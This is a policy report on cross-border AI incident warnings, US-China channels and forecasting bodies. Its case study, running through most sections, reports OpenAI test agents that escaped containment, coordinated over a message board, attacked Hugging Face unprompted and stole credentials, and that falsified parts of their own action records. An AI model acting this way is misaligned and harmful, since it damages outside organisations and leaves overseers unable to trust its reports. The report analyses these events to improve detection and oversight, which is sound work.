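| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
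| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

### Where the warning stopped

The warning did not go beyond OpenAI. The June alert came two weeks before the break-in. After the July alert, OpenAI told the maker of the internal software about the flaw the agents had used, but the leaders responsible for incidents didn't realise that the agents were communicating or why it mattered. The company concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. It didn't know about the breach until a week afterwards, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

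The developer had not recognised the warning, so no government could have passed it on. Hugging Face did report the attack, but could say only that an unknown AI system was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) suggested that the attacker had either bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or used an open-weight model, but both guesses were wrong.

Suppose the victim had been a cloud company in Shanghai. Its investigators would have seen hundreds of agents working together, and might have found the name of an OpenAI server, as Hugging Face did. Chinese officials might then have asked the US government whether this was an American attack. If an American official had asked OpenAI on 15 July, the company might well have denied it in good faith, and China would have learned five days later that the denial was false. It would have been safer for the US government to say that it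 didn't know yet and that developers were searching their records.

An incident channel should therefore let governments ask questions as well as send notices. OpenAI and Hugging Face worked out what had happened by comparing evidence. OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files its agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack. Governments could make the same comparison without exchanging full records. The victim's government would send a short list of stolen keys and server names, and developers in the other country would search for them.

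Finding the cause takes much longer. The METR team first arrived on 29 July and published its findings four weeks later. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation of an incident's root causes could take weeks or months, but a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. Investigators also can't assume that an agent's records are accurate. In about 7% of the records METR evaluated, agents had successfully falsified small parts of the account of their actions.

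Hugging Face could respond before it knew who was responsible. It ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware. But when it tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers. OpenAI later gave the company special access to its models for defence. Victims in other countries may also need such access, and it would be better to arrange it before an attack.

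In another case, Australia later said that one of OpenAI's agents had breached an Australian government health data portal, according to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster. A channel between the United States and China would not have helped Australia.

### What the United States and China have agreed

In November 2023, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. The talks, held in Geneva, produced no joint statement. Neither the talks nor the 2024 agreement on human control of nuclear weapons created a way to report an AI incident.

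Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. The Washington summit in September led both governments to announce a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their texts, which are nearly the same. The American text says the next exchange will take place "by November 2026", and the Chinese one says in November.

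The two texts also use different names for the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese text keeps "AI". China's foreign ministry said only that it respects the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The difference is harmless as long as both sides mean all AI systems, but an official could later argue that an ordinary chatbot was not "super intelligence" and that its failures were not covered.

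At the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, the US and Chinese leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump gave no details of the guardrails, Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. In a later report, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), VOA found no mention of this second agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

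| Subject | In the governments' written texts | Only said by officials | Not defined in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | The two countries will set one up | | What counts as an incident, how soon to report it, and who answers |
| Dialogue | An exchange on risks and benefits in or by November 2026 | Before Shenzhen, Bessent expected the countries to share best practices for testing models before release | How often it will meet, and which experts will attend |
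| Human control | Decisions to use nuclear weapons (2024) | All military decisions made with AI | How either side would check |
| Guardrails | | The leaders agreed that some are needed | What they are |
| Companies | | | Whether they must report incidents so that governments can pass them on |

In September, it was unclear which incidents would qualify for the U.S.-China channel and what each side would tell the other, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The investor Stephen Wu also asked who would be at each end, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. These questions matter most to the people who have to run the channel, and neither government is known to have answered them by early December.

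Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The American rules described earlier are state laws, and California's might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face. Triolo also expects the channel to need technical staff, perhaps from existing AI safety institutes. Technical staff would help because a diplomat is unlikely to know whether an unusual server log matters.

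### Choosing a threshold

Experts who spoke to VOA had different incidents in mind. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks, and says that both leaders should quickly hear about anything affecting control of nuclear weapons.

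If agents had broken into a Chinese equivalent of Hugging Face, Triolo's trigger would have required a notice as soon as OpenAI knew, but Chan's might have required none, because the attack injured nobody and stopped within days. A threshold based on harm keeps the number of warnings low, but it leaves out near misses, and warnings arrive after the damage.

Developers could use signs that they have lost control of an agent as an earlier trigger. OpenAI is drawing up internal rules on which behaviour staff must escalate. Its examples include attempts to get past a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and getting round another organisation's security. These rules are for the company's own staff, but governments could adapt them. One possible version has four levels:

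| Event | Who should hear | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| An agent has entered a system abroad without permission | The owner of the system and its government | 24 hours after discovery, even if the cause is unclear |
| An agent has left its test environment and reached the internet | The developer's government, which sends partners a short summary | 72 hours |
| An agent has tried to get out, but the safeguards held | Partner governments, as part of a total | Every three months |
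| A victim suspects foreign AI agents but can't tell whose | Governments of countries with leading developers, as a question | First reply within 24 hours |

Under these rules, the unauthorised internet access in late May would have called for a notice at the second level, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The notice might not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI resumed testing in July even though its own staff had found a serious breach, and a foreign government would have known less than those staff. But officials who had received the notice would have had a reason to call OpenAI when Hugging Face announced that unknown agents had attacked it.

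The second level could also produce many notices. If five developers each lost control of agents as often as OpenAI has reported (more than 80 times), partners would receive about 400 notices, most of them about events that never affected anyone outside the company. Governments could start with the first and fourth levels and add the second once they had staff to read the notices.

### What aviation and nuclear power can teach

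In December 1974, a plane flown by the American airline TWA hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an instruction, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood a similar instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

Since 1976 the American space agency, NASA, has run a confidential reporting system for aviation. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send in accounts of mistakes and dangerous situations. NASA's staff can call them with questions, and they remove the names before adding the reports to a public database. NASA has no power to punish anyone. The aviation regulator doesn't use the reports for enforcement, and it usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. These protections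 don't cover accidents or crimes.

An AI exchange could copy the separation between the body that receives reports and the one that punishes. It could also accept reports from individual employees. At OpenAI, a few people saw warning signs in May and June that senior staff missed, and a confidential outside body might have connected them. Removing names would work less well than in aviation, because there are hundreds of airlines but only a handful of frontier AI developers, so a description of an escaped research model could easily identify the company.

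Aviation also has international rules for accidents. The country where an accident happens notifies the countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft, and they can send representatives to the investigation. For AI, the victim's country would notify the developer's country, which makes sense when the victim finds out first. But the victim's country may not know which country to notify. Hugging Face could not tell which model had attacked it, whereas investigators can identify an aircraft by its registration number and maker's name.

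The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires a country to warn others when an accident has released radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release could cross a border and affect another country's safety. Countries adopted it in September 1986, after the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April. The Soviet Union had announced that accident two days after the explosion, once workers at a Swedish power station had detected radiation. Under the convention, the country concerned must immediately tell those that may be affected what happened, where and when, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. It must then send further details as it learns them and respond to questions. Each member names a contact point that is always available.

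Most of the convention would suit AI. It lets a government send a few facts first and fill in the rest later. It also covers accidents that are likely to release radiation but haven't yet done so, which would be a useful model for reporting an AI agent that has reached the internet. The convention sets no numerical threshold for when a release matters for another country's safety, so governments have to use their judgement. That suggests the United States and China could start with a rough threshold and improve it.

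The main difference from nuclear accidents is that AI incidents can be harder for other countries to detect and trace. If a country stays silent about a nuclear accident, its neighbours can measure the radiation and use the wind to trace it back, as they did after Chernobyl in 1986. An AI agent may work through hijacked accounts in several countries and leave few clues to its origin. A convention for AI would therefore depend more on developers keeping good records and searching them when another country asks.

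### How many countries could pass on a warning

The World Internet Conference's November 2026 report assessed how well prepared 24 countries are to govern frontier AI. Only six had what it calls relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Seven had them for notifying other countries, sharing cases and holding joint exercises. But 16 had them for monitoring risks, which means many countries may notice a danger without a settled way to report it or warn other countries.

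The researchers graded each country from public records such as laws, official announcements and membership lists. They answered yes-or-no questions and used the answers to assign one of five grades, S, A, B, C or D. S and A count as relatively stable. For an A in incident reporting, a country needed an official channel for AI incidents, a formal duty to report them, and a published record of handling a specific case since 2024. For an A in cross-border work, it had to have taken part in a multinational exercise involving AI since 2024, and to have either signed an agreement on sharing AI risk information or issued a safety notice jointly with a foreign body.

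These rules make both results look better than they are in one respect. A country can get an A for incident reporting without collecting any near misses. It can even get an S, because an official response to an incident in a public database can substitute for covering near misses. In the cross-border category, a country can get an A with one exercise and one joint notice, even if it has never agreed to warn anyone.

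In another respect, the results may be too low. The researchers marked an arrangement as absent if they found no evidence of it in the sources they searched, so a confidential agreement between two intelligence agencies would not count. They also excluded general cybersecurity rules that don't mention AI, although a government might well use those rules in an emergency. They stopped collecting evidence on 31 August 2026, before the American and Chinese announcement in September.

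The sample isn't representative of the world either. It has 13 high-income countries and only three lower-middle- or low-income ones (Egypt, Ethiopia and India), and the researchers chose countries partly because public information was available. Countries outside the sample are probably less prepared on average.

A warning also needs one capable government to send it and another to act on it. The 24 countries form 276 possible pairs, but the seven with stable cross-border arrangements form only 21, or 8%. Even this assumes that any two of the seven would warn each other, which the study doesn't show. The report recommends specialist contacts in each country, agreed criteria for escalation, and deadlines for responding. It also cites a World Health Organization exercise in April 2026 in which countries practised passing on information about a disease outbreak. A similar exercise for AI could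 start with an unexplained attack by AI agents and measure how long each country takes to find out whether one of its developers is responsible.

### False alarms, spying and silence

Serious incidents are rare compared with the odd things agents do every day, so even a good monitoring system will raise mostly false alarms. Suppose developers examine 10,000 unusual episodes a year, of which ten are serious. A check that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 2% of the rest will produce about 200 false warnings, so only about 4% of the warnings will be real. If human reviewers then dismiss 95% of the false warnings and one of the nine real ones, eight real warnings and ten false ones will remain. That number is manageable, but the review takes time, and OpenAI's experience in June shows that reviewers can dismiss a real warning.

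If a false alarm embarrasses the official who sent it, the next warning will probably come late. Governments can reduce this problem by separating technical queries from formal notices. Engineers in different countries could ask each other about a suspicious pattern without either government having to say that an incident has happened. If the evidence held up, a government would send a formal notice stating its level of confidence, and could withdraw it without penalty.

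A warning can also give the recipient intelligence about the sender. If Washington had told Beijing in June that an unreleased American model had taken control of software meant to contain it, Beijing would have learned something important about American hacking ability. Describing the flaw would have been worse, because the software's maker didn't hear about it until 6 July and other organisations used the same product. The first notice should therefore identify who is at risk and what they should do, but leave out how the agent got in. Triolo told VOA that the channel could stay useful in periods of tension, but that its durability would depend on how it protects sensitive information.

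A government could also abuse the channel by describing a deliberate attack as an accident. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, says it is unclear how either country would assure the other that AI agents in its infrastructure weren't part of a deliberate attack. A phone call alone wouldn't be enough, but the sender could offer evidence that is hard to fake, such as stopping the test at once, returning stolen data and letting an outside investigator see the agents' records. A suspicious government might still reasonably keep its defences on alert until the investigation ended.

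Earlier channels between the United States and China have gone unanswered or unused in several crises. The United States and the Soviet Union, by contrast, set up a hotline after the Cuban Missile Crisis and used it dozens of times, according to War on the Rocks. Washington and Beijing announced a similar link between their presidents in 1998, but *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recounts that calls went unanswered after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American and a Chinese aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. China also left a separate defence line unused during crises in 2022 and 2023.

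That defence line requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call. In OpenAI's timeline, the last theft of Hugging Face's data came 44 hours after the first confirmed leak from its servers, so the attack would have been over before a call could begin.

Using the channel regularly might make silence less likely. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue that draws on the two countries' talks about military safety at sea. They find that such dialogues can last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in taking part. The AI channel could carry a short message every month, even if only to say there was nothing to report. A missing message would then be a sign of trouble, and the people at each end would already know each other.

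This wouldn't force anyone to answer in a real crisis. Crisis Group judges that the existing arrangements have helped stability but that the two sides have implemented them imperfectly, partly because their interests in reducing risk differ. A second route would be prudent, for example through a third country's safety institute or directly between companies, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did.

### What forecasters can learn from incident records

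Most incidents that forecasters can study come from public databases. The AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, accepts submissions from anyone. Its editors check them and group reports about the same event. The OECD's monitor uses software to scan global news and sort events into incidents and hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm). Both are good for finding examples and noticing new kinds of failure, such as the first attack by an agent on another company.

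Both databases depend mainly on journalists, so they miss events that no reporter hears about or considers interesting. These include most near misses inside companies and many harms in places with few reporters or in languages the databases cover poorly. Even when a company publishes a total, as OpenAI has, a database editor can't tell from it what happened in each case. News stories also rarely give the model version.

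News counts can't provide a failure rate, because nobody knows what share of incidents reaches the news or how much use produced them. Suppose a database records 100 incidents one year and 200 the next. If journalists found 5% of incidents in the first year and 8% in the second, the true number rose from 2,000 to 2,500. If people also used AI three times as much in the second year, the rate per use fell by 58%, even though the database shows twice as many incidents. Only developers can supply the amount of use. NASA similarly warns users of its aviation database that because reports are voluntary, their number doesn't show how common an event is.

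The Hugging Face investigation gives forecasters more data. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If that means at least 20,000, no more than 6% used the message board, but 58% of those that did then joined the attack. The 700 attackers shared a model and influenced one another, so their failures were not independent. Still, the figures suggest that letting agents communicate can turn a fairly uncommon fault into a large attack.

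The agents' behavior depended heavily on the test conditions. Forlini reports that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board were among the hardest 22%. OpenAI later found that when it added the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get to a similar test, models attacked infrastructure over 100 times less often. So the rate in the July test would greatly overstate the danger from ChatGPT, and anyone who looked only at ChatGPT's record would greatly underestimate the danger from tests inside a company.

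The research model behind most of the attack was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), so computing power alone would have given forecasters little reason to single it out. The model's unusual persistence with impossible tasks was more informative, and testers in other countries could look for the same trait in their own models. They can't repeat the original test exactly because OpenAI hasn't published the instructions it gave the agents.

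## Combining the evidence into a common assessment

To combine test scores, incident records and expert opinions into a forecast, someone must decide how much weight to give each. Governments are more likely to accept the forecast if they helped choose who decides, but a government with too much influence can remove conclusions it dislikes.

For the forecast about a freely downloadable model that finds serious software flaws without help, a group of assessors would first define the event precisely, set a date (say, the end of 2027), and gather the evidence. Each would then write down a probability before seeing anyone else's.

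If ten forecasters say 10% and ten say 70%, the median is 40%, which none of them believes. All twenty might sign a statement that such a model "could emerge soon", but a hospital couldn't use that statement to decide how many engineers to hire. The group should publish both figures and explain the disagreement, which might be about whether Chinese developers will keep releasing their best models. It would need the outcomes of a few dozen such forecasts, not just one, to see who judged better.

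### Two reports for governments

Governments have two main international assessments of AI to draw on, the *International AI Safety Report* and the work of the UN's scientific panel.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Set out the evidence on general-purpose AI, at the request of the governments that met at Bletchley Park | Assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, except military ones |
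| Authors | More than 30 writers, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio | 40 experts, whom the General Assembly appoints for three years from the Secretary-General's list |
| Review | Outside experts, government-nominated advisers, companies and civil society comment, and the writers decide | The panel sets its own procedure, and the UN doesn't approve its findings |
| Power to demand information | None | None |
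| Frequency | January 2025 and February 2026, with two short updates in between | Every year, with briefs on urgent subjects |
| View of the future | Trends, survey forecasts and four scenarios for 2030 | Short-, medium- and long-term developments, without dates or probabilities |

Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the UN panel's task is to analyse "existing research". The panel may consult outside experts informally, but no company or government has to answer. Bengio and colleagues also worked from published evidence. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and other companies reviewed their draft and could correct mistakes about their own models, but only if they chose to.

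The UN panel wrote its first report in about three months, mostly in more than 60 online meetings, and left wider consultation with outside experts for later. It also had to invent its own working methods. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, says in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments couldn't agree on detailed rules and settled for a vague resolution. Developing countries wanted governments to have some link to the panel's administration, but rich countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence.

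### Which governments back them

Twenty-nine countries, including India, Brazil, Kenya, Britain, France and Germany, nominated advisers to the 2026 Safety Report, as did the EU, the OECD and the UN. The United States did not, although the leading American developers reviewed the draft. China's government nominated an adviser, but no Chinese developer appears among the reviewers. Nominating an adviser falls well short of endorsing the report, since the advisers gave only technical feedback and Bengio and colleagues state that the report doesn't necessarily represent any government's views.

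The General Assembly created the UN panel by consensus, so no government formally opposed it at that point. Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, recounts that the Assembly voted to appoint the panel's members in February 2026. The United States objected to the appointments. According to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, an American representative said the country would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes may influence. The representative also complained that the selection had not been transparent.

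The UN replies that its open call drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, and that three of its bodies reviewed the candidates independently (United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*). This describes the procedure but doesn't explain why these 40 people were better than the other applicants. Despite the objection, American scientists have joined the panel. It has two American and two Chinese members, the most the rules allow from one country, and all members serve in a personal capacity. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai praised the panel for reaching agreement on core issues so quickly.

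Governments discuss the panel's findings at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days that is also open to companies, researchers and civil society. The Dialogue can't make rules, but it includes countries that rarely have a say. According to a UN estimate in the panel's report, 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, take no part in the main discussions of AI governance. The two chairs of the second Dialogue have to consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities before its work feeds into a wider UN review. That will be the first real test of whether governments accept a shared view. The UN review could also change the panel's terms or end its work.

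### How the Safety Report described 2030

The Safety Report's discussion of the years to 2030 shows how assessors handle incomplete evidence. Bengio and colleagues started with the resources that go into AI. The computing used for the largest training runs had grown about fivefold a year, and better methods let developers get two to six times as much out of the same computing each year. There looked to be enough chips and energy for this growth to continue until about 2030 if investors kept paying for it.

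They then extrapolated METR's time horizon, which at an 80% success rate was about half an hour and had been doubling roughly every seven months. If that trend continued, AI systems would complete software tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. Finally, they used surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute. One asked how likely it was that, within a few years, AI would make six years' worth of progress in two. The median answer was 20% among AI experts and 8% among superforecasters.

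This evidence didn't point to a single future, so the writers added four scenarios from the OECD and called all of them plausible.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | How it could come about | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly does tasks that take people hours, but makes mistakes and needs a lot of help | Larger training runs stop paying off, or money and chips run short | The speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off after 1960 |
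| Progress slows | A useful assistant that can correct its own errors but struggles to learn new skills | Existing methods bring smaller gains | The discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | An expert collaborator that completes many digital tasks a person would need a month for | Computing, data and methods keep improving | Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power on chips |
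| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive work and revises its own strategies | Breakthroughs, with AI doing more of the work of developing AI | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

The writers expressed uncertainty by attaching conditions to their projections, giving ranges, saying where experts disagreed and listing what nobody knew. They also marked references from AI companies with an asterisk, so readers can see how much of the evidence comes from firms with a stake in the answer. But they gave no probabilities for the scenarios, which run from stagnation to superhuman AI. Almost any outcome would fit that range, so readers can learn little from checking the forecast against what happens.

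Readers should treat even the more precise numbers with care. The section's summary gives a possible 125-fold growth in training compute by 2030, while the main text gives roughly 3,000-fold. Both figures follow from fivefold yearly growth, but the first covers three years and the second covers five. A planner who read only the summary would expect the largest training run to be about 25 times smaller than the main text implies.

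### What the writers lacked, and what happened next

Companies held much of the missing evidence. The range of two to six for yearly gains in efficiency compounds over four years to anything from 16-fold to about 1,300-fold. Developers could narrow that range by sharing figures from their own training runs. Bengio and colleagues also found very little evidence on how much AI was speeding up AI research. Eight months later, METR estimated a speed-up of 1.9 times for Anthropic. Making six years of progress in two would mean a speed-up of three times. One company's scores can't show how much AI is speeding up research across the whole field, but they are much better evidence than the forecasters had.

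AI progress soon outpaced some of the projections. Experts had given a 50% chance that AI would score 75% on undergraduate-level problems from FrontierMath by 2030. By July 2026, the best score across the test's three main levels was 88%, according to the United Nations panel. If METR's time horizon had doubled every seven months, it would have reached three hours around the middle of 2027. METR reported a three-hour horizon in May 2026, about a year early, although it had changed its set of tasks in the meantime.

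These results count against the scenario in which progress stalls, at least for mathematics and software. They are weaker evidence about the other abilities in the scenarios, such as learning on the job or handling physical tasks. The usage figures from OpenAI and Google also suggested slower progress in practice. If the writers had given each scenario a probability in February, they could now publicly revise it and explain which result had changed their minds.

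The choice of trend matters even more over longer periods. Starting from half-hour tasks, doubling every seven months for four years leads to tasks of about 58 hours, or seven working days. Doubling every four months, the fast end of the UN panel's range, leads to about 2,000 hours, or a full working year. An assessment that gives only the middle of this range would hide the difference between an assistant that can finish a week's project and one that can finish a year's.

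The UN panel's view of the future is vaguer. The panel expects early agents in the short term, networks of agents and closer links with robotics in the medium term, and self-improving agents in the long term. It gives no dates, so nobody can check these expectations and they aren't useful as forecasts. The panel had little time, and its next report would be a good place to add a few questions with dates and probabilities.

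### Three accounts of losing control

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues concluded that AI systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control. In September, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief, on the attack on Hugging Face. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) reported that a real system had now met the three conditions for losing control that researchers had long warned about: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. In November, the World Internet Conference still described the conditions that could trigger catastrophic risks as insufficiently understood.

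Bengio led the first group and co-chairs the second, so the change doesn't reflect a dispute between rival schools. The attack was new evidence, but the definition of loss of control had also changed. The Safety Report defines it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. OpenAI's agents don't meet that definition, because people stopped them. The UN panel's definition covers any situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. That includes the attack, because OpenAI had clearly failed to constrain its agents reliably.

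A forecaster asked for the chance of "loss of control by 2028" could honestly give two very different answers, depending on how they define loss of control. Assessors should agree on a definition before they compare probabilities. The UN panel doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it also doesn't treat uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable.

### Climate reports and flu samples

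Advocates of an international assessment of AI often cite the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which governments set up in 1988. It has scientists review published studies and does no research of its own. Experts and governments comment on the drafts, and governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line, which makes it hard for a government to reject the summary later. The IPCC also gives ordinary words fixed meanings, so that "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%.

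Oweke says a full cycle of the procedure takes six to seven years and that approval has become harder as climate change has become more political. That pace is tolerable for climate reports because the physics doesn't change between them. But if the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every seven months, it will grow more than a thousandfold in six years.

The World Health Organization (WHO) has coordinated a very different system for influenza since 1952. Laboratories in more than 120 countries collect samples from patients throughout the year and send some of the viruses to a few specialised centres for comparison, in cities such as Atlanta, Beijing, London, Melbourne and Tokyo. Every February and September, experts use the results to recommend which strains the next season's vaccine should protect against. They have to decide by a fixed date with whatever evidence they have, and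 the next flu season shows how good their choice was.

The influenza network is the better model for forecasting AI over the next year or two. It keeps the data current, lets several laboratories examine the same sample, and ends in a decision that people can check. The IPCC's method suits questions on which evidence builds up slowly, such as the effect of AI on employment. Its fixed vocabulary would be useful for both.

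In a version for AI, national institutes would send each other test transcripts and incident records every month. A few well-equipped institutes would test each new open-weight model on a common set of tasks. Twice a year, a group of forecasters would publish probabilities for perhaps twenty events, including the one about software flaws, and score its earlier forecasts.

Even good surveillance can miss a late change. In 2014, one of the main flu strains changed after experts had chosen the vaccine strains in February, and that winter's vaccine reduced the risk of illness in the United States by only about 19%. An AI exchange would have the same problem if a developer released an unexpectedly strong model just after a forecast. But the exchange could publish a correction within days, while vaccine manufacturers need months to update a vaccine.

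The biggest difference is that a doctor can take a swab from any willing patient, but an institute can't test a closed model before its release unless the developer agrees. The influenza approach already fits open-weight models. For unreleased models, institutes would need a legal right of access or a standing agreement with each developer.

The network also depends on rewarding the countries that contribute. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians might not be able to afford. In 2011 WHO members agreed that manufacturers using the network would help pay for it and promise vaccines or other help in a pandemic. Kenya might reasonably ask for something similar. If its police report how criminals use an AI model in Swahili, the developer should fix the model's safeguards in that language and tell Kenya when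 it has done so.

### What scientists have agreed among themselves

Scientists can sometimes agree on things that their governments can't. Since October 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together senior Chinese and Western researchers, including Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed red lines for AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out harmful cyberattacks on its own or deceive its makers. Later that year, in Venice, they called on governments to set up authorities to detect and respond to AI incidents.

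The statements are useful evidence that experts in rival countries fear similar things, but they are less useful for deciding whether something has gone wrong. The red line on cyberattacks covers attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to, but the statement gives no figure for how much damage counts as serious. The participants also bring no data from their governments or employers, so they can't say how close today's models are to a line.

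The Singapore Consensus, which researchers from several countries first published in 2025, has the narrower purpose of listing research that would make AI safer. It groups this research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and keeping control after release. An exchange could use it as a list of subjects on which rivals already want the same answers. But it doesn't show how likely each risk is, and governments haven't promised to pay for the research.

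### A Shanghai organisation and an inspectorate

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025 and launched it in Shanghai a year later. China presented it mainly as a way to spread AI's benefits, especially to developing countries, and to coordinate rules. The organisation could help forecasters if Chinese developers gave it incident counts or test results that they don't publish. It might also offer training and computing power to countries that can't run their own tests.

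The Shanghai-based organisation is unlikely to become the place where everyone shares evidence. The United States objected even to a scientific panel within the UN, so it is very unlikely to send sensitive data to Shanghai. The International Network of testing institutes includes the United States but not China. The two countries could still run parallel tests on the same open-weight models without waiting for a body that includes them both.

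Other proposals would give a new body the power to inspect. In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested an authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for the most capable AI projects. This authority would inspect systems, require audits and test whether developers met safety standards. Later that year, the researcher Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a less intrusive version. Their proposed body would certify that a country regulates its developers properly, and members would refuse to trade in AI products or chips with countries that failed certification. In 2024, the UN's advisory body on AI considered an international agency but didn't recommend creating one yet. It proposed the scientific panel and the Dialogue instead.

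The IAEA's history shows why a right to inspect may not be enough. Before the 1991 Gulf War, its inspectors visited the nuclear sites Iraq had declared and missed a secret weapons programme. Governments later drew up an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access. An AI inspectorate would face the same difficulty with undeclared internal models, since inspectors can't tell what a data centre's computers are training by looking at the building.

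Certification would avoid sending foreign inspectors into American or Chinese companies, but it would rely on national regulators that often can't see internal models either. Neither version has much chance while the United States refuses to cede authority over AI.

A smaller step would be to let a few assessors read confidential evidence. The EU's own panel of independent experts comes close to this. The Commission appointed the panel in June 2026, and it can alert the AI Office to systemic risks, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Under the AI Act, the panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer. However, it covers only models on the European market, and its first duty is to European regulators.

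An international version might have six readers, bound to secrecy and acceptable to the developers' home governments. They would read METR's unredacted reports and whatever files the AI Office and national institutes could lawfully show them. They would then publish two probabilities for each event, one based on public evidence and one on everything they had read. If the first was 30% and the second 60%, other governments would learn that the confidential evidence was worrying without learning its contents.

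Outsiders would have to take the second number on trust, though they could check the readers' forecasting record over time. A rival could also infer from a large gap between the numbers that a breakthrough had happened, so the readers might need to publish broad ranges for the most sensitive subjects.

### Four objections

Critics say that international bodies are too slow, though the UN panel was fairly fast by diplomatic standards. It published its first report four months after its first meeting, and its brief on the Hugging Face attack came out ten weeks after the attack ended. The IPCC needed two years to publish its first report, according to *How the global community can come together to understand AI’s risks*, a late 2024 article on the OECD's AI site. But ten weeks is far too long for a warning, and evidence collection for the Safety Report ended two months before publication.

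A faster procedure would probably mean less checking. Oweke notes that the panel's briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. The Oxford proposal *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested a sensible compromise in which working groups publish preliminary drafts immediately and final versions after consulting a wider group of experts. Assessors could update a table of forecasts every month and leave the long explanations for the annual report.

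The complaint that these bodies water down their findings is partly right. The UN panel's mandate includes recording scientific disagreement, but Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel's first report presents a consensus and acknowledges disagreement only by saying that no member has to endorse every point. They want the panel to describe competing views, state how confident it is in each and explain how it reaches decisions. The September brief, however, is blunt, and the press release describes the traditional model of safeguarding as "unravelling". Not needing government approval probably made such language easier to use.

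The drawback of that freedom is that no government has to accept the conclusions. The Oxford proposal would have let an advisory council review the annual report and add footnotes. If the council included governments, a minister who disagreed could say so in a footnote without changing the scientists' text. For forecasts, governments could go further and publish their own probability next to the panel's.

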